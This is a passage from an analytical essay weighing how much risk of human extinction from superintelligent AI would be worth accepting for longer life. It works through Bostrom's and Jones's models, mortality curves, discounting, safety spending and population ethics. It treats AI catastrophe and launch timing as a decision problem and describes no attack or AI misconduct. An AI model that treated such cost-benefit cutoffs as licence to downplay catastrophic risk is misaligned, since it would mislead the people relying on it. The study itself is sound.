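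Bommier and Bertrand Villeneuve applied the idea to evaluating safety programmes. They estimated that current practice puts too little weight on reducing young people's risk of death, because a death at 20 is what someone averse to a short life most wants to avoid.

### What people choose in experiments

Doctors and health economists have tried to measure the curve directly. One method is to ask people how many guaranteed years of life they would like as much as a gamble over years of survival. In the 1970s Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker interviewed 14 patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery gave these patients a better chance of surviving five years than radiation did, but some patients died during the operation. Most of the 14 disliked gambling with their next few years, and for some, their own preferences made radiation the better choice.

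The sample was tiny, and the people in it were seriously ill, so they had good reason to care about the near future. But their choice resembles the one about AI. Bostrom compares building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

A second method is the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many years in good health would be as good as a longer period in worse health. José María Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues used it in 2006 to value 43 long-lasting health states, then tested which curve best predicted people's answers about lives in which their health changed over time. A power curve predicted these answers better than a straight line or an exponential curve, and the best-fitting power was 0.65. In 2005, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto had estimated both power and exponential curves and also found that added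 years lose value.

According to Bostrom, estimates of α typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85. People with values in this range would exchange the coin-flip for a guaranteed 28 to 35 years. By Jones's method, with 1% discounting, they would accept a 17% to 22% extinction risk in return for halved mortality. On this evidence, the second premise is false as stated, because added years do lose value, though far more slowly than extra consumption does.

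The measured curvature may be too high, too low, or irrelevant to the question. Many people underweight even chances, and in laboratory gambles over money they commonly treat 50% as though it were 42%. If they do the same with years of life, someone who accepts 31 guaranteed years instead of the coin flip has a true α of about 0.93, not 0.74. The answers are also hypothetical, and nobody can check them against real choices about 80 years of life. The most serious weakness is that the questions cover only years or decades, so the estimate offers some evidence about a life twice as long as ours but very little about one that lasts a thousand years.

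### Bostrom's 1,400 years

Bostrom's paper depends on this kind of extrapolation. He asks what risk would be worth taking for people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. He assumes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

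In his simplest model the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. With a probability x that everybody dies, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97.1% passes. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. These figures are far above Jones's because the gain is 35-fold instead of twofold and because later years get full weight. Bostrom adds a more modest case in which life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, and there the limit is 33.3%.

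Discounting shrinks the prize enormously. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth 18.2 discounted years and 1,400 are worth 32.6, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Extending life further hardly helps. A life that never ended would be worth 1/0.03, or 33.3 discounted years, which gives a limit of

1 − 18.2/33.3 = 45%.

Someone with 40 years left who discounts at 3% should therefore never accept more than about a 45% risk of death for longer life alone, even for immortality. At 1%, the limit is 71%. Constant discounting caps the value of length much as a γ above 1 caps the value of consumption. But people alive today are much further below the cap on length than the cap on consumption.

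Bostrom's table for 3% discounting is consistent with this. If safety research makes no progress, the best policy in the table is to launch at once when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%.

He then applies a curve to length of life. Appendix D of the paper gives it as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is a total of *quality-adjusted life years*, a unit in which a year in poor health counts as less than one. He discounts those years before applying the curve, at 3% in the main case. This γ is the curvature of length, not of consumption, so it is clearer to write 1 − γ as α. His main value for γ is 0.26, or α = 0.74, and his alternatives are 0.15 and 0.35. He describes 0.26 as typical of the health-economics literature and doesn't tie it to a particular experiment.

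The effect on his results is modest. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how long to wait before launching while safety research reduces the danger, assuming that life afterwards would be twice as good. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 6.7 years without the curve and 8.4 years with it, which lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 20.6%. With the strongest curvature, the wait is 9.0 years. The curve has a larger effect when progress is slower. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years.

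Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion "does not radically alter the overall picture." That is true of his tables, but they are too coarse to show one of the larger changes. In the now-or-never version of the same case, with life twice as good and 3% discounting, the curve lowers the highest acceptable risk from 72% to 61%. His tables skip from 50% to 80%, so they show "launch" at 50% and "never" at 80% with or without the curve.

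The curve also applies to a smaller gain than it seems, because discounting has already reduced a 35-fold gain in years to less than twofold, or about 3.6-fold counting the better quality of life. The next table leaves out the quality gain and compares different ways later years could lose value.

| How later years lose value | Guaranteed years as good as a coin-flip between 80 and none | Highest acceptable risk for going from 40 expected years to 1,400 |
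|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 | 97% |
| α = 0.74, no discounting | 31 | 93% |
| 1% discounting | 32 | 69% |
| α = 0.5, no discounting | 20 | 83% |
| 3% discounting | 20 | 44% |
| α = 0.74 applied to years discounted at 3% | 15 | 35% |

A person with α = 0.74 and a person who discounts at 1% give almost the same answer to the coin-flip, but for 1,400 years the first would accept a 93% risk and the second 69%. The second pair agree even more closely on the coin-flip and differ by 39 percentage points on the 1,400-year gamble. These gaps appear because a power curve rises without limit, while a discounted sum levels off. We can't tell from questions about 80 years which describes people better at 1,400, so I would not put much trust in any cutoff for lives of that length, including the ones in this table.

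The last row uses Bostrom's form, which implies more caution than the experiments he draws on. Someone with the preferences he assumes would trade the coin-flip for 15 guaranteed years, while α = 0.74 alone implies 31. This is the double counting to expect from Bommier's result. Experimenters who ask about undiscounted years measure impatience along with dislike of risk, and Bostrom discounts the years again before applying their curve.

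In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks the whole exercise misdescribes what people want. He writes that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about their real preferences.

Haggstrom's guess that people would recoil from the offer is plausible, though he cites no survey. Aversion to risk about length of life can't explain that reaction. To refuse a 1% risk in exchange for 1,400 years, a person without discounting would need an α below 0.003, and she would then prefer a certain extra second of life to an even chance of 80 years. People who recoil must have other objections. They may care what happens to humanity after them, doubt the promise, or see no appeal in living for centuries.

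### Whether very long lives would be worth living

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for the last of these attitudes in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. He discusses a character in a play by Karel Čapek, a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42. She has become indifferent to everything. She stops taking the elixir and dies.

Williams thought death can harm people because they have what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. But he claimed that no such desires could last forever. If a person's character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone like her, and become bored. If her character changes enough to keep life fresh, it is unclear why she should care now about the stranger who will enjoy it.

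John Martin Fischer answered the first half of the dilemma in the 1990s by pointing out that many pleasures are repeatable. People can keep enjoying good food, music and friendship if they leave some time between occasions. Williams also seems to picture a fixed stock of possible experiences. Trammell's argument about new goods applies here too, because a person who had exhausted everything available in 1700 would not have exhausted what is available today.

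The second half is harder to dismiss. Derek Parfit argued that people can reasonably care less about their distant future if they will have few psychological connections to it. If those connections fade by 1% a year, the effect is the same as discounting at 1%, and the highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years is 69%.

Even if Williams is right, the result depends on when the tedium begins. With no discounting, Bostrom's 97% falls to 79% if nobody gets anything from life after another 200 years, and to 62% if the limit is another 100 years. Years beyond the limit add nothing, but they needn't subtract anything either, because a person who has had enough could refuse to prolong their life, as Čapek's heroine did. Williams's essay is about eternity, and his worry applies to Jones's scenario of a 200-year life expectancy only for the people who live longest.

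The case for accepting risk is weaker if added years lose their value earlier. Bostrom discusses what he calls the "full cup" stance, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much beyond it brings little further benefit. His average person is in her early thirties with 40 years left, so she already expects to live to about 70. Longer life then helps her only by making it more certain that she reaches that age. If her yearly risk of death were constant, this benefit would still justify a 36% risk of extinction. The true figure would be far smaller, because death rates are low in middle age and most people of 30 already live past 70.

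Bostrom rejects the stance because he suspects it confuses age with what usually comes with age, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. If medicine restored youthful health, and friends and family were still there, he sees no reason why years after the seventieth would stop mattering. He also cites a study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and relatives or others answering for them underestimated how reluctant they were to trade time for health.

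The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, though it compares a sick year with a healthy one, not an 81st year with a 41st. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Bostrom's case. If poor health takes away no more than a twelfth of a year's value, it can't be the main reason why life after 70 seems to offer little. Restoring health also couldn't make life twice as good, though he assumes in most of his tables that it would. With γ = 2, even unlimited consumption couldn't make life twice as good on Jones's scale.

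The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk still depends on health in the added years. Suppose AI turns 40 remaining years into 80 and nobody discounts future years. If the second 40 years are as good as the first, the cutoff is 50%. If they are 22% worse, like life at 65 in the surveys Hall and Jones used, it is 44%. If they are only half as good, because medicine delays death but not frailty, it is 33%.

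## Would AI deliver a gain this large, and compared with what?

In Jones's model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy only because people don't age, and his 25% cutoff depends on that doubling. Real death rates climb steeply with age, so halving them would give most people eight extra years or fewer. The cutoff also depends on the assumption that, without AI, mortality would stay at its present level forever.

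### Halving death rates when people age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adults' death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. The *Gompertz law* gives the death rate at age a as

m(a) = A·e^(βa),

where A sets the overall level and β is the slope. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* puts β at about 0.085, which means that from age 40 onwards a man's risk of dying rises by about 9% with each birthday. The time it takes for the risk to double is ln 2/β, a formula that *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* applies country by country. For American men it comes to just over eight years.

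Because the risk of death doubles every eight years, a treatment that halved death rates at every age would give everyone the risk now faced by someone eight years younger. A man of 60 would face the risk that a man of 52 faces today. But his risk would keep doubling every eight years, so at 68 he would face the risk that a man of 60 faces today.

Extending the fitted line back to birth gives a life expectancy of 79 years, and halving death rates would raise it to 87. The next table shows how much extinction risk this gain would justify for people of different ages, if consumption stays constant and each person counts only her own remaining years.

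| Age | Expected years left today | With death rates halved | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, 1% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 79 | 87 | 9% | 6% |
| 40 | 40 | 48 | 16% | 13% |
| 80 | 10 | 14 | 32% | 31% |

With Jones's constant death rate, the cutoffs would be 50% and 25% at every age. A steeper slope would lower the table's figures a little further. If β were 0.1, halving mortality would add about seven years, and the undiscounted cutoffs would be about 8% for a newborn and 15% for someone with 40 years left.

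At Jones's discount rate, halving mortality justifies an extinction risk of about 6% for a newborn, not far above the 4.9% that his planner would accept for faster growth when γ = 2. Most of the difference between the risks worth accepting for wealth and for longer life comes from the assumption that life expectancy doubles.

The law fits less well at the extremes of age. Death rates fall during childhood, and some data show them rising more slowly after 80. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes this slowdown to faulty records. If the slowdown is real, halving mortality would add somewhat more years than the table shows, because death rates in old age would be closer to the constant rate Jones assumes.

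The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's modest case, in which remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. He suggests that medicine might achieve this without changing the underlying process of ageing. On the American curve, giving a 40-year-old 20 more years without slowing ageing would require preventing about five in every six deaths at every age.

### What a doubling would require

Doubling life expectancy by cutting death rates equally at all ages would require about an 800-fold reduction. Curing both heart disease and cancer, the leading causes of death, would add only about six years. Each causes roughly a fifth of American deaths, and removing a fifth of deaths at every age adds ln(1.25)/β, or about 2.6 years. In 1990, the demographer Jay Olshansky and two colleagues similarly estimated from detailed American death records that eliminating all cancer would add about three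 years to life expectancy at birth.

The gains are small because someone saved from one disease of old age is soon likely to get another. According to *Hacking Aging*, the incidence of cancer and stroke doubles with age at almost the same rate as mortality, which suggests that a single process of decline underlies all three.

Slowing that process would have a far larger effect. If β fell from 0.085 to about 0.037, so that the risk of death doubled every 18 or 19 years, life expectancy would double to 158. If ageing stopped altogether at 40, a man's yearly risk would stay at 0.17% and he could expect to live another 575 years. Jones's scenario therefore requires a treatment for ageing, and such a treatment might well raise life expectancy far beyond his 200 years.

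Nothing in biology seems to rule this out. *Hacking Aging* points out that no natural law requires death rates to rise exponentially, and that they can stay flat for long periods or even fall with age. Kirkwood's *Deciphering death* (2015) describes how researchers gave up the idea of a universal law of mortality as they found other patterns in other species and in very old people. But doctors can't work out how to slow ageing in humans just from knowing that some animals live a long time.

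Demographers disagree about how much further life expectancy will rise. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, repeatedly exceeding supposed limits. Olshansky and colleagues replied in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990, and judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Even if Oeppen and Vaupel's trend continued, doubling a life expectancy of 79 would take over 300 years. An AI that halved mortality within a few decades would have to raise life expectancy faster than even the trend that optimists rely on.

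### AI's record in medicine so far

Some AI developers expect a break of that size. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that lifespans might double to about 150. He argued that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century.

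The comparison with the twentieth century is weaker than it looks, because much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and preventing one such death adds decades of life. Few children now die in rich countries, so another doubling of life expectancy would have to come from extending the lives of people who are already old, whose risk of dying doubles every eight years.

The clinical evidence is for much smaller benefits. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug extends life. In the same year, Recursion dropped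 a drug it had found with AI for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

A new drug can be valuable to patients while barely changing life expectancy. Completely curing a disease that causes 1% of deaths at every age would add about six weeks to the average life. The trials therefore provide some evidence on whether AI can help find drugs, but almost none on whether it can slow ageing.

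Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general ability would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He expects much more from superintelligence, and he models mortality as falling as soon as it launches. But trials and distribution would still take time after a launch. If Jones's planner launched today and mortality halved only after 20 years, the highest extinction risk she would accept for longer life, with consumption held constant, would fall from 25% to 18%.

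### If longer life would come anyway

Because mortality in Jones's model never falls without AI, his planner credits AI with every year of life that medicine might have added by some other route. If ordinary research would halve mortality after T years, AI only brings the improvement forward, and with constant consumption the cutoff becomes

δ* = 25% × (1 − e^(−0.02T)).

The cutoff is 11% if the same advance would otherwise arrive in 30 years, and 4.5% if it would arrive in ten. The planner still loses the whole future if the AI kills everyone, but she gains only the years of life saved during the wait.

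When people age, the effect of a delay depends greatly on how old they are. The next table again uses the American death rates, without discounting.

| Age | Cutoff if mortality would otherwise never halve | If it would halve in 30 years | If it would halve in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 9% | 0.3% | less than 0.1% |
| 40 | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 80 | 32% | 32% | 22% |

A newborn loses almost nothing by waiting 30 years for the treatment, because she is very likely to be alive when it arrives and won't need it much before then. An 80-year-old is unlikely to live that long.

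If mortality would halve at about the same time without the dangerous AI, faster growth is the only benefit that AI adds in Jones's model. With γ = 2, faster growth would justify an extinction risk of about 4.3%, slightly less than the original 4.9% because lower mortality also lowers the effective discount rate.

Bostrom considers a more extreme version of this possibility. In his model, a system capable of superintelligence already exists, and the question is how long to hold it back while researchers make it safer. He assumes the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for another year, 5% for five more years and 2% thereafter. The table gives the best delay when the system is available immediately, under different assumptions about the death rate during the delay. The "very low" rate, 1 in 1,400 a year, is the one he expects after a successful launch.

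| Initial risk | Mortality unchanged, 3% discounting | Mortality very low, 3% discounting | Mortality very low, 1.5% discounting | Mortality doubled, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

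Delays of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows sharply at those points. The longest delays occur in scenarios with both low mortality and a lower discount rate, so the difference isn't due to medicine alone.

Some people launch even though they already die as rarely as they would afterwards, because Bostrom also assumes that life after a launch is twice as good. Without that assumption, they would gain nothing from a launch to offset the risk.

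He adds that the mere expectation of a medical advance could change the decision. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since most of them could expect to live that long. The wait would add less risk of dying than a ten-year wait does at today's death rates. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time would more likely be for the worse, for example because weaker AI systems had helped to spread biological weapons.

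### When waiting makes AI safer

Jones's cutoff compares launching an AI now with never launching it, which leaves out the option of launching it later. As Bostrom points out, a heart patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon than to have surgery today.

Bostrom derives a rule for when to stop waiting, which applies to Jones's planner too if consumption is constant. If safety work reduces the extinction risk at a continuous rate s, she should launch once the risk has fallen to

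(reduction in yearly mortality)/(r + s),

where r is the effective discount rate without AI. Each year of waiting costs the lives that the new medicine would have saved. In return, it reduces the extinction risk and postpones whatever risk remains. When s is zero, the rule gives Jones's 25%.

| Fall in extinction risk for each year of waiting | Risk at which Jones's planner should launch |
|---|---|
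| None | 25% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 2% |

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. The risk is already below the cutoff, so launching now is better than never launching. The future is worth 53.3 discounted years of life per person if the planner launches now, compared with 50 if she never does. But if she waits 15 years, until the risk is down to 4%, it is worth 60.3. She would give up two-thirds of the possible gain by launching now just because the risk is below the cutoff.

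Bostrom recommends shorter delays, partly because he assumes that AI would save more lives. His constant death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to match 40 years of remaining life, also overstates how many people would die during a delay. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people are at ages when death is still unlikely. With no discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate would lower the risk at which people alive today should launch AI from about 19% to about 6%, though this threshold would gradually rise as they grew older.

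Houlden finds a weaker case for waiting when AI brings only growth. He considers an AI that raises growth to 30% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and asks whether a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause reduces welfare because it delays the gains from growth. It helps when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.9%. The largest improvement is 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

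Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. She waited 5 years in one case and 13 in another, which lowered the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. At higher values of γ, she didn't pause at all in his original results. In 2025, however, he reported an error in the code for this calculation, which had picked the best choice among similar options instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some further cases, so the original results are poor evidence against long pauses. Houlden also cautions that a pause wouldn't make AI safer unless people used the time for safety research.

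Waiting can also help by giving researchers time to test how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. If a system passed one test before any safety work, the estimated risk would fall to about 20%, and if it failed, the estimate would rise to about 80%. A planner with a cutoff of 25% would therefore reject the untested system but accept it if it passed. The best plan in this model is a rule for responding to test results rather than a single launch date or cutoff.

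### Paying to lower the risk

In his 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI's existential risk, Jones assumes AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. His cutoffs are based on a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones's baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that is left. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. This totals 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.67%. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

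The paper shows why an acceptable risk may still be worth reducing. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a 4.9% risk in exchange for faster growth if the only alternative were forgoing that growth. When she can also pay to reduce the risk, she gives up nearly a sixth of income for ten years, even if the risk is only 1%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Giving future people a modest weight raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

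Nobody knows how much such sums would reduce the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, how much of it spending could remove, how effective the spending was, and other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. The average depends on his choice to treat useless spending and highly effective spending as equally likely. In the United States, the baseline would mean spending more than $4 trillion a year, and safety researchers would probably struggle to use that much money well.

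In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's value of life with the value implied by government spending on asteroid defense. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, including on a successful asteroid deflection test in 2022, and that this cut the risk of a strike destroying all or much of the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same horizon.

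The comparison shows that governments may spend far less than Jones recommends, but it is weaker evidence about how much people value survival. Paying $0.75 million to save a life shows only that the buyer values it at least that much. Chevalier can treat the price as the full value only if she assumes that further spending would have reduced the risk just as cheaply. She also acknowledges that her estimate of the reduction is a rough guess. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

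Chevalier also points out that safety benefits countries that don't pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. If one country slows its AI development, others may speed up. A government in that position can't secure the delay that a single planner would choose. If a rival were about to launch an AI with a 40% risk of killing everyone, launching one with a 39% risk first would improve everyone's chance of survival, assuming both would bring the same medical benefits to all countries if people survived. Yet both risks are far above Jones's cutoff.

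## Whose years are counted

If AI would halve mortality and nothing else ever could, the extinction risk worth accepting might be anywhere from zero to more than 50%, depending on how many people are born afterwards and whether they count. Jones's figure of 25% applies to a planner who counts everybody, in a world where people who live longer also have more children.

### When longer lives mean more people

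In Jones's main model, births each year are a fixed share of the population. If births and mortality are both 1% a year, the population stays steady and couples have two children on average. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy, and because the chance of a birth each year stays the same, couples then have four children on average. The population grows by 0.5% a year and is 2.7 times as large after two centuries.

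People who would be born only if mortality fell account for much of the 25%. Jones sets the pure discount rate 1 percentage point above the birth rate without fixing either rate, so a birth rate of 1% implies a discount rate of 2%. At those rates and with constant consumption, halving mortality adds 16.7 discounted years of life per person alive today. People already alive gain 6.7 of those years, and people who would be born anyway gain 3.3. The other 6.7 go to people who would otherwise never exist.

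The cutoff therefore changes if births respond differently to longer lives:

| Births after mortality halves | Population | Cutoff for halved mortality, constant consumption | Cutoff for halved mortality and 10% growth, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of the population | Grows forever | 25% | 29.0% |
| Same number each year | Doubles, then levels off | 17% | 21% |
| Half as many each year | Stays the same | 0% | 4.9% |

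The second row resembles Jones's example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, where doubling life expectancy justifies a 50% risk. The entire 50% comes from having twice as many people alive at any time. If births halved as lives doubled in length, total welfare would not change, and the cutoff would be zero.

### Longer lives in place of new ones

The birth rate and the mortality rate affect the planner's sum only through r = ρ − b + m. If both fall by half a percentage point, r stays at 2%. Each year, the same number of people are alive and consume the same amount as without these changes, and the planner doesn't care whether they are the same individuals as a century earlier. She would therefore accept no risk for the medical benefit, and with γ = 2 the cutoff returns to 4.9%, the risk that faster growth alone justifies. If the birth rate fell by only a quarter of a percentage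 point, longer life would justify a risk of 12.5% with consumption held constant.

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to what would happen. A World Economic Forum article (2018) discusses limiting births to prevent overcrowding in a long-lived world. It concedes that such limits would be politically very difficult, but argues that denying people longer lives would be at least as hard on them. Births might also fall without limits, as they already have in most rich countries. But people who stayed fertile for a century might have second families, and a world made much richer by AI could more easily support them.

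The philosopher Peter Singer used similar arithmetic in the early 1990s to argue against developing a life-extension drug. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes his scenario as a prolonged middle age in a society that keeps its population stable, so that half as many people are born. It also gives a calculation by the philosopher Russell Blackford. One billion people who live 150 years at 4.5 units of happiness a year enjoy a total of 675 billion units. Two billion people who live 75 years enjoy the same total at 4.5 units a year and a larger one at any higher level, so the drug lowers total happiness if the added years are even slightly less happy than ordinary ones.

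Singer's planner would therefore reject the drug even if it were perfectly safe. With the population held constant, longer life can justify a risk only if it makes the average year better. A 10% improvement would justify a risk of about 9%.

Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, argued that the average year would be better. He cited research suggesting that people are happiest late in life, but his argument extends this pattern from ordinary old age to ages that nobody has reached. He also expected the happiest people to be the keenest to live longer, an argument that seems sound but limited.

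In *Moral pluralism versus the total view*, Blackford rejects the test itself, arguing that morality involves more than producing the largest sum of happiness. According to a summary of the paper from IEET (2009), a technology-ethics institute, we should ask which policy would be more benevolent, and developing the drug would be, even in Singer's scenario. Benevolence usually means kindness to people who exist, so Blackford's answer, though attractive, gives little weight to the people whom longer lives would replace, and how much weight they deserve is the point in dispute.

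### Whether long lives are better than more lives

Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, reduced the disagreement to one comparison. In outcome A, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion do the same. In outcome B, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year is equally good, so total well-being is the same. A total utilitarian has no preference between A and B, but many people think B is better.

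If we use an average instead of the total, the answer depends on what we average. B has the higher average well-being per life, since each life is twice as long. But the average well-being of the people alive in any given year is the same in both, so a planner who maximised that average would see no value in longer lives. Arrhenius also points out that a planner who maximised average well-being per life might add very bad lives to a population if this raised the average.

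John Broome's *critical-level* theory gives B a clearer advantage. It subtracts a fixed amount, k, from each person's lifetime well-being before adding up the results. If a short life contains w units of well-being and each generation has n people, A is worth 2n(w − k) and B is worth n(2w − k). B's total is higher by nk because k is subtracted n times instead of 2n times.

This could bring back a high cutoff even if births fell. On Jones's scale, 100 years at today's consumption are worth 600 units. If k is 240, the value of 40 such years, the ten billion short lives in A contribute 360 units each, or 3.6 trillion in total, and the five billion long lives in B contribute 960 each, or 4.8 trillion. A society choosing between A and a gamble on B should then accept up to a 25% chance that nobody lives at all.

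But a critical level that high has ugly consequences. A person who lives 30 good years has 180 units of well-being, 60 below the critical level, so under this theory her existence makes the world worse. Adding six such people lowers the total by 360. Adding one person whose life contains more suffering than happiness, with a well-being of −60, lowers it by only 300. The theory therefore ranks adding the miserable life above adding six happy but short ones. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion and treats it as a decisive reason to reject the theory.

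Arrhenius also doubts that critical levels explain why people favor longer lives. Broome's example is a couple who can either extend their existing child's life or have another baby. Most people would extend the child's life, but Arrhenius thinks this is because the child would otherwise be worse off, whereas a baby who never exists loses nothing. Parents also have special duties to the children they already have.

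According to his alternative, *comparativism*, an outcome is worse in one respect if someone in it is worse off than she could have been. That is true of the first five billion people in A and of nobody in B. Arrhenius concludes that this view, too, has implications we should reject. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) agrees that the literature lacks a fully compelling reason to prefer extension, and offers a new account that applies to individual people, animals and humanity as a whole.

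Comparativism would in any case do little for future generations. Using AI would change when people met and had children, so before long almost everyone born would be a different person from those who would have been born without it. They couldn't complain that they would have lived longer in the other future, because they wouldn't have existed in it, so the complaint is available mainly to people who are already alive.

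### If only people alive today count

On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today, the number of future births no longer matters. Each person considers only whether AI improves her own prospects. If her death rate and consumption are constant and she discounts her own future at 1% a year, halving mortality again justifies a 25% extinction risk.

People may be much less patient than that. *The Paradox of Doom*, also by Growiec and Prettner, puts the discount rate at about 5% a year in macroeconomic models and about 33% on average in experiments. The cutoff would be about 8% at the first rate and 1.5% at the second. But Growiec and Prettner stress how uncertain the experimental estimates are, and few people would save for retirement if they discounted at 33%.

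Age matters too, especially if waiting makes AI safer. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch brings the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom assumes. An American's chance of dying in the next year is about 0.2% at age 40 and 5% at age 80. Launching today gives people of either age an 80% chance of survival. If they wait a year, a 40-year-old's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises to 82%, while an 80-year-old's falls to 78%.

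If each person could choose the launch date and didn't discount the future, the 80-year-old would launch immediately. The 60-year-old would wait about five years, until the risk was 12%, and the 40-year-old about 14 years, until it was below 5%. No date suits all three, even though they agree about every fact and value their own years in the same way.

Bostrom recognizes this conflict and adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. He says a *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore launch sooner than someone who weights everyone's benefits equally.

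Much depends on whether old people, who have few years left but have already had many, count as badly off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a treatment that would let them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. That seems right when both would otherwise die at the same age. But the example doesn't settle how to choose between an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old who might die in an AI catastrophe, because the 20-year-old would then have had a far shorter life.

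The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so a self-interested majority would probably vote to wait. Bostrom worries that the delay could go on forever, because if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may want to wait another few decades. He expects competition between AI developers to prevent endless delay, unless one company or international body controls the decision.

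### Objections to counting only the living

Most people would regard it as a catastrophe if everybody became infertile, even if they otherwise lived out long and happy lives. But if only the well-being of existing people counts, and they don't mind being the last generation, nothing has gone wrong.

Haggstrom makes a related objection to Bostrom's calculations. Many living people, including Haggstrom, care about future generations, so a sum of their own future years leaves out something that matters to them. This objection works even on a person-affecting view, because it concerns what existing people want.

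Bostrom considers concern for others, but mainly for other living people. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may accept an earlier one for their grandparents', so he thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out. He acknowledges in a footnote that people may also care about possible future generations. The cancellation is plausible for the timing of a launch, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill both groups and prevent any descendants.

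How much concern for posterity lowers the acceptable extinction risk depends on how many years of life AI would add. Suppose a 40-year-old values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of her own life. If AI would halve death rates and give her eight extra years, this concern lowers the highest risk she should accept from 16% to about 9%. If AI would give her 1,400 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. With a gain that large, concern for posterity makes little difference unless it is enormously stronger than in this example.

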